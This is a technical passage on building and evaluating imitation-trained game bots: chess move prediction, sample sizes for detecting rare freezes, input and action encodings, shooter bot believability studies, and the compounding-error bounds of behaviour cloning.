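Averages also hide failures in situations that make up a small part of the test. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves. Their test set, taken from Zhang and colleagues, omits opening moves and everything after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds, on the grounds that moves under time pressure are noisier. They also left these hurried moves out of training. These omissions make the test a cleaner measure of chess understanding, but someone playing the bot online will often reach the omitted positions.

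In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical models on 1.8 billion positions, including hurried ones, and gave only one of them clock information. The model with clock information predicted 56.2% of moves in games from May 2026, against 55.5% for the other. The gap grew to 2.45 percentage points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left, but such positions made up only about 3% of the test, so they contributed less than a tenth of a point to the overall difference.

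The difference in behaviour was easier to see. In these positions, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4%, and the one without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the first model the same boards with plenty of time on the clock, its rate dropped to 9.0%, so time pressure made it play worse, as it does people. The models also predicted how long a person would think. People took 1.2 seconds on average, while the model with the clock predicted 1.3 and the one without it predicted 3.1. A bot that paused for three seconds with almost no time left would look odd and often lose on time.

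Dziwniel and Lu did not test their models on human opponents, who may notice other things. After games against the first Allie, players complained about blunders late in the game and about long pauses when only one move made sense. The pauses fit how the model worked, since it predicted one thinking time for the whole position rather than one for each possible move. The complaint about late blunders is harder to explain, because Allie's predictions got more accurate towards the end of games. Perhaps a few blunders are memorable when everything else is going well. The players also knew they were facing a bot, and Zhang and colleagues suggest a blind test.

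Move prediction is also a poor measure of individual style. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training Maia-2 on particular players' games raised average accuracy by only 0.5%, and treats move accuracy as a limited guide to whether a bot plays like one person rather than another.

All of these prediction tests start from positions that people reached, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues tested the first Allie on games made of random legal moves, which soon lead to positions unlike any in human play. In human games, its top-ranked move was legal essentially every time, even when the king was in check, which leaves few legal moves. In random games with the king in check, it was legal 96.6% of the time. A chess program can reject the illegal 3.4%, but most video games have no such list of legal moves to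 catch a bot's senseless actions.

### How many matches are enough?

Suppose 100 judges each see a different pair of clips and 50 of them pick out the bot. The usual margin of error for a proportion p from n independent verdicts, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.10

The true rate could be from about 40% to 60%, so a bot that most judges can recognise may still appear to pass. Reducing the margin of error to three percentage points takes about 1,070 verdicts. The verdicts also have to be independent, and 100 verdicts on the same six pairs of clips provide much more information about those clips than about the bot.

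Rare breakdowns are harder still to detect in this way. Take a bot that freezes in 1% of its matches but otherwise plays so well that judges can only guess. Even if the judges watch whole matches and always recognise a freeze, they will identify the bot

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 50.5%

of the time. It would take around 38,000 verdicts to bring the margin of error down to that half-point. Short clips are worse. If matches last ten minutes and each freeze lasts 30 seconds, a random 12-second clip has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of including any part of one. A hundred such clips would probably all look fine, with only a 7% chance that even one shows the problem.

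Developers can skip the judges and count freezes directly, but they still need many matches. If a bot freezes with probability p in each match, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no freezes in 300 matches is (1 − p)^300. With p at 1%, this is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

A bot that freezes in 1% of its matches has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 300 without a freeze. If a bot completes 300 test matches without freezing, the upper limit on its freeze rate is therefore about 1%, with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this limit is three divided by the number of clean matches, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. Even after a clean test of 300 matches, a game with 100,000 bot matches a day could still have 1,000 freezes daily.

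These figures also assume that the test matches are like the ones players will have. If the bot freezes only when someone climbs onto a certain roof, and no tester does, 300 matches without a freeze put no upper limit on how often it will freeze once players discover the roof.

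## How are imitation-trained bots built, and how human do they look?

Before training a bot on recordings, developers must decide what it will perceive, what form its actions will take, whose play it will copy and how long it can take to make each decision. These choices affect both how well the bot can play and how human it can look. For example, a bot that cannot hear footsteps will not turn round in response to them.

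### Pixels or rays

The most general input for a bot is the picture on the screen. Its developers can train it on any game they can record, without access to the game's code. Pixels2Play, a bot from the company Player2, works this way. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) describes an open version that shrinks each frame to 192 by 192 pixels. On a monitor 1,920 pixels wide, a distant enemy ten pixels across becomes a single pixel. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a bot that works from one slightly larger frame at a time, so an enemy who steps behind a wall vanishes from its input. The researchers found that adding past frames did not help in their action games.

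Pictures can also differ between training and play in ways that people don't notice. Early versions of Pixels2Play predicted actions well in recordings but played badly. Yue and colleagues traced part of the problem to video compression, which affected the recordings but not the live game, and to two resizing programs whose outputs looked identical. They narrowed the gap by using a single resizing program and randomly varying the training pictures.

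A studio has access to its own game's internal data but little computing power to spare, because drawing the graphics uses most of it. Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, therefore gave their bots distance readings from rays instead of pixels. The researchers, from modl.ai and Riot Games, the maker of the shooter VALORANT, built a similar game for two teams of two. Their program casts rays from the bot's forehead in 225 directions and records how far each one travels before it hits something, with separate readings for enemies, teammates, smoke, walls and other kinds of object.

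The rays are one to three degrees apart near the crosshair and up to 25 degrees apart at the sides. A bot that detects an enemy at the edge of its view therefore has only a rough direction to turn in, and may need several movements to get on target, as people do. Rays could miss a distant enemy that falls between them, so the program sends an extra ray towards each important object in view and stores the result in the nearest grid cell.

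The bot's inputs also include the sounds of footsteps, shots and explosions from eight directions, and the distance to the nearest enemy. The researchers do not say whether this enemy must be visible. If the bot receives the distance through walls, it has information that no human player has.

Because people take time to react, a player's key press responds to something that appeared a moment earlier, but the recording software pairs it with the picture on the screen at the time of the press. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, examined this delay while training bots on twelve games. Developers could shift the recorded actions back to match what prompted them, but a bot trained on the shifted recordings might react faster than any person.

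### Encoding keys and mouse movements

A keyboard and mouse allow too many combined actions for a network to sensibly give each one a separate probability. Suppose a game uses 50 keys, a player can hold up to four at once, and the developer sorts mouse movements into 20 sizes horizontally and 20 vertically. There are 251,176 possible sets of keys and 400 mouse movements, which makes about 100 million combinations, not counting mouse clicks.

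Pixels2Play predicts the parts of an action one after another instead. There are eight: four for keys, two for mouse movement and two for mouse buttons. Each prediction takes the earlier ones into account, and the probability of the whole action is their product:

π(a|s) = p(a₁|s) × p(a₂|s, a₁) × … × p(a₈|s, a₁, …, a₇)

The network now needs only eight short lists of options. It can still learn that people rarely hold "forward" and "back" together, because the first key is an input when it predicts the second.

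Mouse movements vary continuously, and developers often sort them into bins that are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), a system for open-world games, uses 21 bins in each direction. It has separate sets for menus and the game world, because the same mouse movement moves a pointer in menus but turns the camera in the game world. Wide bins can make large turns look mechanical if the bot always uses the same value from each bin. Yue and colleagues instead drew a random value from the chosen bin, using a bell curve fitted to players' movements, and found that this made control smoother.

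Justesen and colleagues matched the bot's aiming options to its rays, so that it can turn directly towards whatever a ray has hit. The exceptions are a few extreme vertical angles, which they moved inwards because players seldom used them. The bot has 11 vertical and 15 horizontal angles to choose from. The 2021 Counter-Strike bot chose its vertical and horizontal angles separately, but when Justesen and colleagues tried this, their bot behaved oddly whenever it had more than one attractive target.

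Suppose one enemy is up and to the left, another is down and to the right, and people aim at each half the time. A bot that chooses its horizontal and vertical angles independently will aim up and to the right a quarter of the time and down and to the left another quarter, so half of its attempts will point at nothing. Justesen and colleagues solved this by having the network choose among all 165 pairs of angles at once.

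### When two different actions are both right

The same problem appears in a more extreme form if a network has to output a single number. Put a pillar in the middle of the corridor, and suppose that half the recorded players turn 30 degrees left to get round it and half turn 30 degrees right. If the network outputs one angle x, and training minimises the squared distance from the recorded angles, the average loss is

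½(x + 30)² + ½(x − 30)² = x² + 900

This is smallest when x is zero, so the bot walks straight into the pillar, which no player did.

A network that gives a probability to each bin doesn't have this problem. At the fork in the road, it can split the probability between left and right, and the bot samples one of the two. The bot could instead always take the most probable action, but if 55% of players went left, it would go left in every match and regular opponents would learn to expect it.

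NitroGen's joystick positions are continuous, and it handles them without bins by a method called flow matching. During training, the program takes a recorded action a, draws some random noise ε, and mixes them in a proportion t between zero and one:

x = (1 − t)·ε + t·a

The network receives this mixture, the value of t and the picture, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. During play, the program starts from fresh noise and moves it in the predicted direction in 16 small steps. At the pillar, noise that starts on the right tends to end up near the 30-degree right turn, and noise that starts on the left near the left turn, so the program is unlikely to produce the average of the two.

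Drawing actions from a distribution also causes problems. Like the chess bot that occasionally draws a blunder, a shooter bot will sometimes draw a senseless action, and at 20 decisions a second even a 0.1% chance means one every 50 seconds on average. The bot may also draw conflicting actions from one decision to the next. At the pillar, it could draw left, then right, then left again, and walk into the pillar. Yue and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network the bot's previous actions as input, after which the bot held keys down for longer and looked more human to them. NitroGen predicts 16 consecutive actions together, which also makes its behaviour more consistent.

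### Whose play to copy

Recordings usually come from many players. The 2021 Counter-Strike bot learned from 95 hours of play on public servers, then from smaller sets of expert play. Justesen and colleagues recorded 28 people whose ability varied widely, including some pairs who were never killed. A policy trained on many players learns a mixture of their behavior, so it may aim like a beginner one moment and a veteran the next. Giving the network memory helps somewhat, because it can then partly infer from its own recent play what kind of player it is imitating.

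To control this, developers can add an input c that describes the player, and train a policy π(a|s, c). During training, c might be the player's rank, and during play the developer sets it to the rank the bot should imitate. Some chess models use players' ratings in this way. The method only works for the kinds of players in the recordings. *AceAction-5M* (2026), a collection of about 5,180 hours of play, includes more than 2,000 hours recorded with full-time staff who all held a Gold rank, so that part of the collection contains few examples of beginners' play.

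Pixels2Play uses text as its extra input. A commercial vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, labeled the recordings with instructions that could have led the player to act as they did, such as "move toward the skull gate". Yue and colleagues tested the bot in a maze in the shooter Quake, where the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. The bot often missed a button without text. All four sizes of the bot's model finished the maze more often when given the instruction "press the red button", although each had only five attempts with the instruction and five without.

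Text could also describe a style of play. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025), the first Pixels2Play paper, gives "play defensively" as an example of an instruction the bot should understand. The maze shows only that an instruction can direct the bot to an object. Yue and colleagues say that their open model follows only simple instructions similar to those in its training data, and they did not test whether it could play like a beginner on request.

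### Deciding in time

A game that draws 60 frames a second has under 17 milliseconds for each frame, and most of that goes on graphics. Justesen and colleagues wanted their bot to make each decision in less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. They trained six networks, labelled A to F by size. Their preferred network, D, has about 15 million parameters (adjustable settings) and takes 9.6 milliseconds per decision. At 16 decisions a second, it uses about 15% of one processor core, so three such bots in a match would use nearly half a core.

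Much of this speed comes from using rays instead of pixels. On the same computer, the network from the 2021 Counter-Strike bot took 24.1 milliseconds to process its pixels, while network C, which is almost as large, took 5.2. Durst and colleagues' movement controller for Counter-Strike, which also reads the game's internal data, needs less than half a millisecond per game step for all the players together, but it controls only where they move.

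Pixels2Play needs a powerful graphics card. Its large network produces one summary of the next action, which a smaller network turns into the action's eight parts. This is about five times faster than having the large network predict every part. On an RTX 5090, one of the most powerful cards sold to consumers, the largest model can make 40 decisions a second, twice as many as it needs. But Yue and colleagues used a second card to draw the game during their tests, and few players have two.

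Magne and colleagues avoided the time limit by freezing the game while NitroGen works out its next actions. They checked that the pauses did not alter the game's physics, and left real-time play to future work. For now, the freezing makes NitroGen unusable in matches against people. It may also inflate the results, because enemies cannot move while the bot is deciding.

Developers can also let the bot act less often. *Player-1* (2026) describes a bot trained on demonstrations from 172 games, with the demonstrations divided into 200-millisecond actions. This gives the network more time to choose each action, but a skilled shooter player can turn and fire within 200 milliseconds, and a bot that chooses one action for the whole period loses some of that timing.

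### Recovering actions from video

People have uploaded far more video of games than any company could pay players to record. The videos show the screen but usually not which keys the player pressed, so behaviour cloning cannot use them directly.

One solution is an inverse dynamics model, a network that works out the action from its effects. A policy has to predict the action at time t from what the player had seen so far. An inverse dynamics model also sees what happened afterwards:

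policy: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)
inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

Here oₜ is the frame at time t, and o_T is the last frame of the clip. The second task is much easier. If the view swings left between two frames, the player almost certainly moved the mouse left, whereas a policy has to predict the movement before it happens. The developer trains the inverse dynamics model on a smaller set of recordings that include key presses, uses it to label the videos, and trains the policy on both. OpenAI labelled 70,000 hours of Minecraft video this way for VPT, the network that later helped teams in the BASALT contest. The method has trouble with actions that have no visible effect, such as pressing "forward" against a wall.

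The first Pixels2Play paper tested how much the extra video helps. A policy trained on only 10% of the labelled recordings soon began to memorise them, and its best perplexity on held-out recordings was 1.40. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perfect predictor would score 1. Adding video with inferred actions lowered perplexity to 1.08 (a drop in loss from 0.34 to 0.08), close to what the policy achieved with all the labelled recordings.

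An inverse dynamics model trained on one game may mislabel the actions in another. *D2E* presents a general model that labels actions in games it was not trained on. Other researchers train a network to create its own codes for the changes between two frames, without recorded key presses. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, describes such codes as useful for discovering what can vary in a game but less suitable as a stable set of controls. A developer would still have to work out which keys each code stands for.

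Magne and colleagues read many players' actions directly from videos. Some players post videos with a small picture of a gamepad in the corner of the screen, on which each button lights up as they press it. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of these videos. Their software compares 25 frames from each video with about 300 known gamepad designs to find the gamepad and crop it out. A network then reads the position of each joystick and the state of each button. To train the network, the researchers pasted gamepads with random button presses onto game footage, which gave them eight million frames for which the correct readings were known.

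They checked the readings against recorded inputs from six games. The network identified button states correctly 96% of the time, and the joystick readings had an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The button figure may be misleadingly high, because players leave most buttons unpressed at any moment, so a network that never reported a press could also score quite well. The researchers then masked the gamepads in the training videos so that the bot could not learn to copy the inputs shown in the corner of the screen.

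NitroGen's developers discarded about 45% of the footage, keeping only sections in which the player was doing something at least half the time, because a bot trained on everything had stood idle too often. This filtering probably made NitroGen more competent, but may also have made it less human, since people do stop to wait, listen and think. Pixels2Play's recordings have a similar bias, because the company told its players to record only active play and checked for a minimum amount of input.

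### How human the shooter bots look

| Bot | Training recordings | Input | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* | 95 hours from public servers, plus expert play | Pixels | Score in matches; positions on the map |
| Durst and colleagues | 123 hours of professional play | Game data | Human judges; statistics of play |
| Justesen and colleagues | 48.6 hours from 28 players | Rays, sounds and game data | Human judges; statistics of play |
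| Yue and colleagues | Over 8,300 hours from more than 40 games | Pixels | Human raters counting faults; scores in two simple games |
| Magne and colleagues | 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games | Pixels | Completed tasks |

The 2021 Counter-Strike bot played about as well as the game's own medium-difficulty bots. Judges rated Durst and colleagues' movement controller as more human-like than scripted bots. In matches between bots, its characters' positions, lifetimes and places of death were distributed much as they are in professional play.

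Justesen and colleagues attempted whole matches, in which two attackers try to plant a bomb and two defenders try to stop them. They compared each network's play with people's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, one averages the bot's distribution P and the human distribution Q to get a third, M, and measures how far each is from M:

JS = ½ Σ P·log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log(Q/M)

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 if they do not overlap at all. Network D's attackers closely matched people in shots fired per round (0.008) and kills (0.002). They matched human average speed much less closely, scoring 0.545, and the network's defenders scored 0.616. Most of the networks kept up a faster pace through the round than people did.

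The close match on kills is weaker evidence of human-like play than it looks, because the bots fought copies of themselves, and two equally clumsy teams can produce as many kills per round as two equally skilled ones. The researchers also compared bot and human positions using the earth mover's distance. Network D's distribution was about 2.5 map squares from the human one in attack and 2.7 in defence, compared with 4.1 in both for the smallest network, which got stuck in several places. They did not report the distance between two groups of human matches, so it is unclear how close 2.5 squares is. Larger networks did not always match people better, as the two largest did worse than D in defence and fired fewer shots than people in some matches.

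Twenty experienced players then watched 32 clips of 15 seconds, half of them showing bots, and decided whether each player was human. Their answers were as follows:

| | "Human" | "Bot" | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of people | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Clips of bots | 30% | 54% | 16% |

Justesen and colleagues see this as a promising sign of realism, because the bots passed for human in nearly a third of the answers. But the judges called real people human twice as often. Leaving out the unsure answers, the judges were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. On the whole, then, these experienced players could tell the bots from real people.

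Even this result may overstate how human the bots look. The researchers selected and edited the clips, and left out periods of inactivity. The 16 bot clips total only four minutes of play, too little to reveal an occasional breakdown. The judges saw no scripted bots, so the study does not establish that imitation-trained bots look more human than the scripted bots studios already use.

Pixels2Play was tested more loosely. Its developers judged that the 2025 version could play simple Roblox games and old MS-DOS games at about a novice's level. For the open version, Yue and colleagues had raters watch the bot without knowing which size of model was playing. The raters counted six kinds of fault: hitting walls, shooting into the air, missing targets, standing idle, shaking the camera, and moving in ways a person would not, such as walking in loops.

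In DOOM and Quake, the smallest model made about 4.0 faults a minute and the largest about 2.8. Raters noted movement that did not look human 16 times in roughly 16 minutes of the smallest model's play, and nine times in 15 minutes of the largest model's. The larger model seems more competent and somewhat more human, although 18 short runs per model is a small sample.

The fault count mixes the two qualities, however. People also hit walls and miss their targets, so a bot with flawless aim would score better without looking more human. Yue and colleagues describe their best model as competitive with human players in a variety of games, but their raters did not score any human play. If they had, a fault count close to the human one would have been better evidence of believability than a low one.

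In one experiment by Yue and colleagues, better prediction did not clearly make a model's play more human-like. Before training a medium-sized model on the ordinary recordings, they trained it on about ten times as much video, in which an inverse dynamics model had labelled the actions. It predicted held-out actions substantially better than the same model without the extra video. But raters did not significantly prefer its play, and its scores in two simple test games hardly changed. They suspect that the model picked up movements from unrelated games that looked out of place in the ones it was playing.

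### Bots for many games

NitroGen's developers tested whether it could complete tasks and did not measure whether it looked human. They gave it 30 tasks, such as beating a boss or reaching a certain place, across ten commercial games, with five attempts at each task. Without further training on any particular game, a single model completed some tasks in games as different as side-scrolling platformers and 3D role-playing games. It did about as well in games that generate new levels each time as in those with fixed levels, which suggests it had not simply memorised routes.

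Magne and colleagues also report that NitroGen "transfers effectively to unseen games". To test this, they left one game out of the training data, then trained NitroGen further on recordings of that game and compared it with an identical network trained only on those recordings. In a 3D role-playing game, with 30 hours of recordings, the prior training improved success in combat by 52%, in navigation by 25%, and in tasks specific to that game by only 5%. These are relative gains. If the network without prior training had won 40% of its fights, a 52% improvement would bring it to 61%. NitroGen's broad training thus helps it learn a new game, especially the skills that many games share.

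The researchers acknowledge that NitroGen only reacts to the immediate situation and cannot plan far ahead or follow instructions. Their data also favours action games played with a gamepad, so they expect it to be weaker at strategy games and other games that depend on planning and a keyboard.

In October 2026, researchers at several universities and at miHoYo, the Chinese studio behind the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail, released GameScaling, a family of models that control games through keyboard and mouse (TechNode, *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse*, 2026). *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models learned from up to 1,600 hours of human play in 80 games. They start from existing vision-language models and output six short actions at a time, covering about 200 milliseconds, according to DoNews'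 *米哈游联合多所高校开源GameScaling游戏AI模型系列*.

The studio followed this in November with Gamer, which receives an image of the screen five times a second and controls the keyboard and mouse. An enemy can therefore be on screen for up to 0.2 seconds before Gamer receives an image of it. *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games* (Sada, 2026) describes footage of Gamer following characters, winning fights and solving puzzles in Honkai: Star Rail's main quests, and completing five mini-games. *miHoYo、ゲームを遊ぶAIの研究成果を公開。AIがゲーム画面を見てキーボード＆マウスを操作* (松本, 2026) reports that the tests covered two side quests and seven mini-games.

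The project describes Gamer's behaviour as human-like, but the evidence in these reports is completed quests, which show that Gamer is competent, not that it plays like a person. 松本 writes that miHoYo intends Gamer for automated testing, such as checking that quests still work after an update. A testing bot has to use the game through the screen and controls, as a player would, but it doesn't have to pass for a person.

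Demonstrations don't have to come from people if the only aim is to complete tasks. Jiang and colleagues used AI agents to turn 568 web games into test environments and to play them. Programs written by an AI agent supplied 88% of the training examples. They read the positions of objects from the game's internal data and pressed the keys. The rest came from a vision-language model that played from screenshots. A bot trained on both achieved 31.2% of the possible progress in 50 games it had never trained on, up from 14.3% before this training. Jiang and colleagues report that it made more progress than *Player-1* and GameScaling, which both learned from human play. They did not test whether the bot looked human, and there is little reason to expect that it would, because most of its examples came from programs.

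## Why does a bot that predicts players well fail in unfamiliar states?

Suppose someone drives laps in a kart-racing game while software records each screen image and the driver's steering angle. A simple model then learns to predict the angle from the image. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) uses this case because the model drove off the track three or four times a lap, and the usual explanations for a bad model don't fit. The model was not too simple, since it predicted the driver's steering with a small error. It had not just memorised the recordings either, since its error on held-out data was close to its error on the training data.

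After a small steering error, the kart drifts from the middle of the road, and the screen shows a view that the human driver, who kept to the middle, rarely saw. The model had few such examples to learn from, so it is more likely to get the next steering angle wrong. Another error takes the kart closer to the edge, where the recordings contain almost no examples. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph.

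Held-out loss averages the bot's errors over the states that players visited. In closed-loop play, the bot's performance depends on its errors in the states that its own actions lead to. The difference between these two sets of states is the policy-induced shift, and Gao and colleagues use nearly the same term for robots. The shift grows through compounding error, in which one mistake leads to unfamiliar states where further mistakes are more likely.

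### From one wrong step to T²ε

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a limit on how much harm this can do. Let a match consist of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 (no harm) and 1 (as bad as possible), and let J(π) be the expected total cost of playing with policy π. The expert is the player whose actions count as correct. For simplicity, we assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

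Let εₜ be the probability that the bot would choose a different action from the expert in the state the expert has reached at decision t. The average of these probabilities over the match is ε, which is what a held-out test estimates. The result is

J(bot) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

To see why, imagine the bot and the expert playing the same match side by side, with the same luck. As long as the bot chooses the expert's actions, both are in the same state and pay the same cost. Their matches separate only when they first disagree. The probability that this happens at decision t is at most εₜ, because until then the bot has visited only the expert's states. After that, the held-out test provides no information about the bot's play. In the worst case, it pays 1 at every one of the T − t + 1 remaining decisions while the expert pays nothing. Adding up over every moment at which the first disagreement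 could happen gives

extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ·(T − t + 1) ≤ T·Σ εₜ = T·Tε = T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of decisions that a mistake can spoil. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the extra cost would be about Tε.

Now take a bot that makes 300 decisions, which is 15 seconds of play at 20 decisions a second. At each decision, it has a 0.1% chance of leaving familiar ground. If it never finds its way back, the chance that it is lost by decision t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, so the expected number of decisions it spends lost is

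Σ (1 − 0.999ᵗ), for t from 1 to 300, ≈ 41

A bot that returns to familiar states in five decisions does much better than one that doesn't. It leaves them about 0.3 times in 300 decisions and loses five decisions each time, or about 1.5 in total. Both bots could get the same score on a held-out test, because the recordings contain few or no examples of play in unfamiliar states.

The bound for this case is T²ε = 90. The actual figure of 41 is less than half of that, mainly because a mistake late in the run has few decisions left to spoil. Some problems do show the same quadratic growth, however. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite one in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. In training, the previous item is always correct, but afterwards the model has to use its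 own last prediction. The expected number of mistakes is then

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

With the same T and ε, that is about 37 mistakes, whereas a test that always supplied the correct previous item would find 0.3.

The bot's play is also uneven, which the average of 41 doesn't show. In 74% of runs it never gets lost, and in the rest it is lost for about 158 decisions, or eight seconds.

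The bot that never recovers does worse in longer runs. Over 600 decisions, it is lost for 149, more than three and a half times as many as in the shorter run. In a ten-minute match of 12,000 decisions, it is lost 92% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the bot that recovers in five decisions. The bound for this match is 144,000 lost decisions, which is useless because the match has only 12,000 decisions. Bagnell suggests treating T as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep causing trouble, rather than the full length of the task. A related quantity, recoverability, measures how much harm a wrong action does if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

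### Mistakes and changes in the world

The proof assumes that the game is the same in the recordings and in the match. But a bot can also reach unfamiliar states because the game or the other players have changed. A patch may alter how the game looks, a new map may have rooms that no recorded player entered, and an opponent may do things that nobody did in the recordings.

Of these problems, better prediction helps only with drift. If a bot copied the recorded players perfectly, ε and the bound would both be zero, and the bot would not drift away from the states those players visited. It could still fail on a new map, and its held-out loss would not measure this failure because the held-out recordings come from the old map.

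In some of the failures described earlier, something other than the bot's own mistakes created the unfamiliar state. The first version of Allie proposed illegal chess moves in positions that random play had produced. Early versions of Pixels2Play received slightly different pictures in live games than in recordings, so their input was unfamiliar from the first frame.

*Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, a University of Maryland study of Counter-Strike bots by Liu, Zheng and Lin, describes how a game update broke the researchers' earlier work. In September 2023, the publisher replaced Counter-Strike: Global Offensive with Counter-Strike 2, which made the radar transparent, moved data in the computer's memory and removed the setting for bot difficulty. A person who knew the old game could quickly get used to a transparent radar, but the pictures used to train a network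 may not have included one.

Opponents can also put a bot in unfamiliar states on purpose. Once players know that climbing a certain roof makes the bot freeze, as in the earlier example, they can climb it every round.

A change to the game world can also start a chain of mistakes. If a patch puts a crate in the middle of the corridor from the earlier examples, the bot may walk into it because no recorded player had to go round it. The bot then turns away at an odd angle and ends up facing the wall. Before the patch, the bot would rarely have stood so close to the wall.

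### Where a Counter-Strike bot got stuck

Liu and colleagues looked for such failures in the published models of the 2021 Counter-Strike bot. They defined a failure state as any in which the bot could not move for more than five seconds. They marked each failure during ten minutes of play on a map that also showed how densely the bot had covered each area.

The bot failed mostly in rarely visited places right next to busy ones, especially near the edges of the map. Compounding error would produce this pattern, since a small mistake can take the bot just off a familiar route. The bot often got stuck facing a wall or a corner, and sometimes looking up at the sky or a ceiling. Liu and colleagues explain that people almost never stand close to a wall while facing it. The recordings therefore contain few examples of how to turn away.

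This explanation is plausible, but the map is indirect evidence for it because it shows how often the bot visited each area, not how often the players in the training recordings did. The bot's busy routes probably follow those of the players, and the original 2021 work found poor navigation in a corner that people rarely visit. But the sparse areas may also be harder to move through. Most of the turns away from walls happened in narrow corridors and at sharp bends, where a small steering error is enough to hit something.

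The study's counts are also hard to interpret. It reports 30 to 42 wall failures a minute for four versions of the bot, but at most 12 five-second failures can fit in a minute. The figures may be totals for the five-minute test sessions, or they may count every wall the detection program found.

The usual remedy is to have a person supply the right action in each state the bot reaches. Liu and colleagues considered this impractical, so they wrote a recovery program that checks the colour of a few pixels. If the centre of the screen is sky blue, the program moves the view down a little at a time until the colour changes. If the small map in the corner shows black in front of the player, which indicates a wall, it turns the bot sideways in small steps. The program records these corrections so that developers can add them to the training data.

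| | Kills per minute, easy opponents | Kills per minute, medium opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Original bot | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| With the recovery program | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| The game's own bots | 2.11 | 2.41 |
| Person who does not play games | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| Strong player | 14.00 | 7.80 |

Liu and colleagues describe the improvement as up to tenfold, but a rate of 0.03 kills per minute is one kill every 33 minutes, so a few lucky kills could change the ratio greatly. With the recovery program, the bot even did better against medium opponents than easy ones, which suggests that chance played a large part. The researchers conclude that the adjustments did not significantly affect performance. They left retraining a bot on the recorded corrections and testing it to future work.

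The original bot's low scores are also strange, since its developers had found that it played about as well as the game's medium bots. Liu and colleagues suspect that running it on different hardware affected it. If so, some of the failures on their map came from the change in hardware and not only from compounding error.

The recovery program may have made the bot slightly more competent, but not more human. It rotates the view in equal steps until a pixel changes colour, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people don't recover this way. A person who walks into a wall usually turns straight towards where they want to go.

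They also trained a separate bot with a method that combines demonstrations and a reward. Its average training loss fell to 0.032, among the lowest of their runs. In the game, it moved randomly for a couple of seconds, then stood still until someone killed it.

### Why longer matches need not be worse

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that the T²ε bound does not mean behaviour cloning is bad at long tasks, although researchers had widely read it that way for more than a decade. The bound treats ε as fixed, but ε depends on how much the bot has learned, and longer recordings contain more to learn from.

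Suppose the chance of leaving familiar states is inversely proportional to the number of recorded decisions. If a hundred recordings of 300 decisions each produce a bot with a 0.1% chance per decision, a hundred recordings of 600 decisions each reduce that chance to 0.05%. Over a 600-decision match, a bot that never recovers then makes about 82 decisions in unfamiliar states, instead of 149 at the original chance. That is 14% of the match, the same share as for the original bot in a 300-decision match. When the recordings lengthen with the match in this way, the number of decisions made in unfamiliar states grows in proportion to the match's length rather than its square.

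The proof uses a property of the log loss. The probability that the bot would take all of the player's recorded actions is the product of its probabilities for each one, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

−log[π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(a_T|s_T)] = −log π(a₁|s₁) − … − log π(a_T|s_T)

The right-hand side is the loss that behaviour cloning adds up. The probability of a whole match also depends on the game's randomness, but that part is the same for every policy. Training therefore picks the policy that makes the recorded matches, taken whole, most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation. Its accuracy depends on the number of independent samples, which here means the number of matches, not their length.

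Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result in terms of the Hellinger distance D. If P(m) is the probability that the expert produces match m and Q(m) the probability that the bot does, then

D² = Σ (√P(m) − √Q(m))²

where the sum runs over all possible matches. Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, |Π| their number, and n the number of recorded matches. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

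D² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n

The length of the match does not appear in the guarantee. The distance D also limits how much the bot and the expert can differ on any score between 0 and 1 for a whole match. Rohatgi and colleagues give examples of such scores from generated text, such as whether a proof is correct. The probability that a judge calls the player human is also such a score, so the guarantee covers believability as well as winning.

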